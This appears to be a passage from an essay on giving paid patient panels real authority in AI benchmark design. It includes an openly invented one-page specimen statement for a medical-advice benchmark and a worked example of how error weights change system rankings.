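The *Evaluation Cards* team also calls its project participatory. Its 12 interviewees came from nine organisations in three regions. The policy specialists among them wanted clear conclusions, so the default view now explains results in plain language. Future users can propose changes through a process that aims for consensus. The interviewees were again professionals who work with evaluations.

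Critics of consultation object that it can provide free labour without giving anyone authority. In a 1969 essay on city planning, which *Evaluation Cards* cites, the policy analyst Sherry Arnstein argued that people who are only consulted are heard but have no power to make sure anyone acts on what they say. A benchmark company could collect patients' questions and opinions without paying them, ignore the inconvenient ones and advertise the result as "designed with patients". The patients' contributions would make the product more valuable and the company's choices look more legitimate.

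Solving this problem requires both paying participants and giving them authority. If 24 patients each spent 12 hours on a panel at $40 an hour, their pay would total $11,520, less than 3% of the low end of the estimated cost of creating FrontierMath. Recruitment, interpreters and staff would add to the total, but cost is a weak excuse for a well-funded designer. Giving the panel authority is harder because the designers must agree in advance to follow a decision they may dislike.

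The panel's authority needs limits, and a reasonable division is to let experts decide what is medically true and the panel decide how much each kind of harm matters. Designers could still undermine this by restricting the panel's options, for example by letting it choose only between weights of 5 and 6. A panel of 24 also can't represent every patient, and whoever selects its members has a good deal of influence over the result.

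### A specimen statement

The following one-page statement is an illustration. The benchmark, the people and the numbers are all invented.

| Night Line: a benchmark of medical advice | |
|---|---|
| Intended claim | A system with fewer penalty points gives adults safer written advice on whether they need emergency care. We make no claim about diagnosis or treatment. |
| Values and their source | A missed emergency is far worse than a needless trip. A paid panel of 24 patients and carers set the weight, and we had agreed to accept its decision. Eight emergency doctors recommended a lower weight, because needless visits delay care for others. |
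| Error weights | 20 points for a missed emergency and 1 for a needless emergency referral. The doctors recommended 10 and 1. We publish the number of each error and the totals under both sets of weights. |
| Excluded people | Children, pregnant women, and anyone who writes in a language other than English. |
| Excluded information | Medical records, photographs and follow-up questions. |
| Secret material | The 600 scored questions (150 emergencies and 450 others) and their answers, so that developers can't train on them. We publish 200 examples and all the scoring rules, and release the secret questions when we retire them. |
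| Funding and access | A health charity paid for the work. No developer paid for it or has a copy of the secret questions. We run every test on our own computers. |
| Permitted uses | Comparing versions of a system, or choosing systems for a local trial. Nobody should buy a system or call it safe on the strength of this score alone. |
| Named owner | Dr Ana Example, director of Night Line, answers for the questions, the scoring and public corrections of misleading claims about the score. Vendors answer for their advertising, and hospitals for how they use a system. |
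| Appeals | Anyone may complain, including patients. Two patients, a doctor and a statistician, all independent of Night Line, can inspect the secret questions and order a correction. They publish a decision within 30 days. |
| Review date | 1 December 2027, or earlier if questions leak. If we miss the date, we withdraw all scores until we complete the review. |

Such a statement lets a reader see when a ranking depends on a value choice. Suppose system C misses 4 emergencies and makes 90 needless referrals, while system D misses 7 and makes 40. With the panel's weight of 20, C has 4 × 20 + 90 = 170 penalty points and D has 7 × 20 + 40 = 180, so C ranks higher. With the doctors' weight of 10, C has 130 points and D has 110, so D ranks higher. The order changes at a weight of about 17. A hospital with a crowded emergency department could reasonably choose D, but it would have to explain why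 it departed from the patients' decision.

The statement also gives Night Line some power to enforce its terms. Night Line runs every test itself, so it can refuse to test the products of a vendor that misuses a score, but it can't stop a hospital from buying a system based on the score alone. A hospital could protect itself by writing the intended claim and the vendor's responsibilities into the purchase contract, so that a false claim would have legal consequences.

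The right to appeal conflicts with keeping the questions secret. A stroke patient can complain that a system gave bad advice, but can't point to a faulty question that only Night Line and the appeal panel have seen. The panel would therefore have to inspect a sample of the secret questions regularly, without waiting for a complaint.
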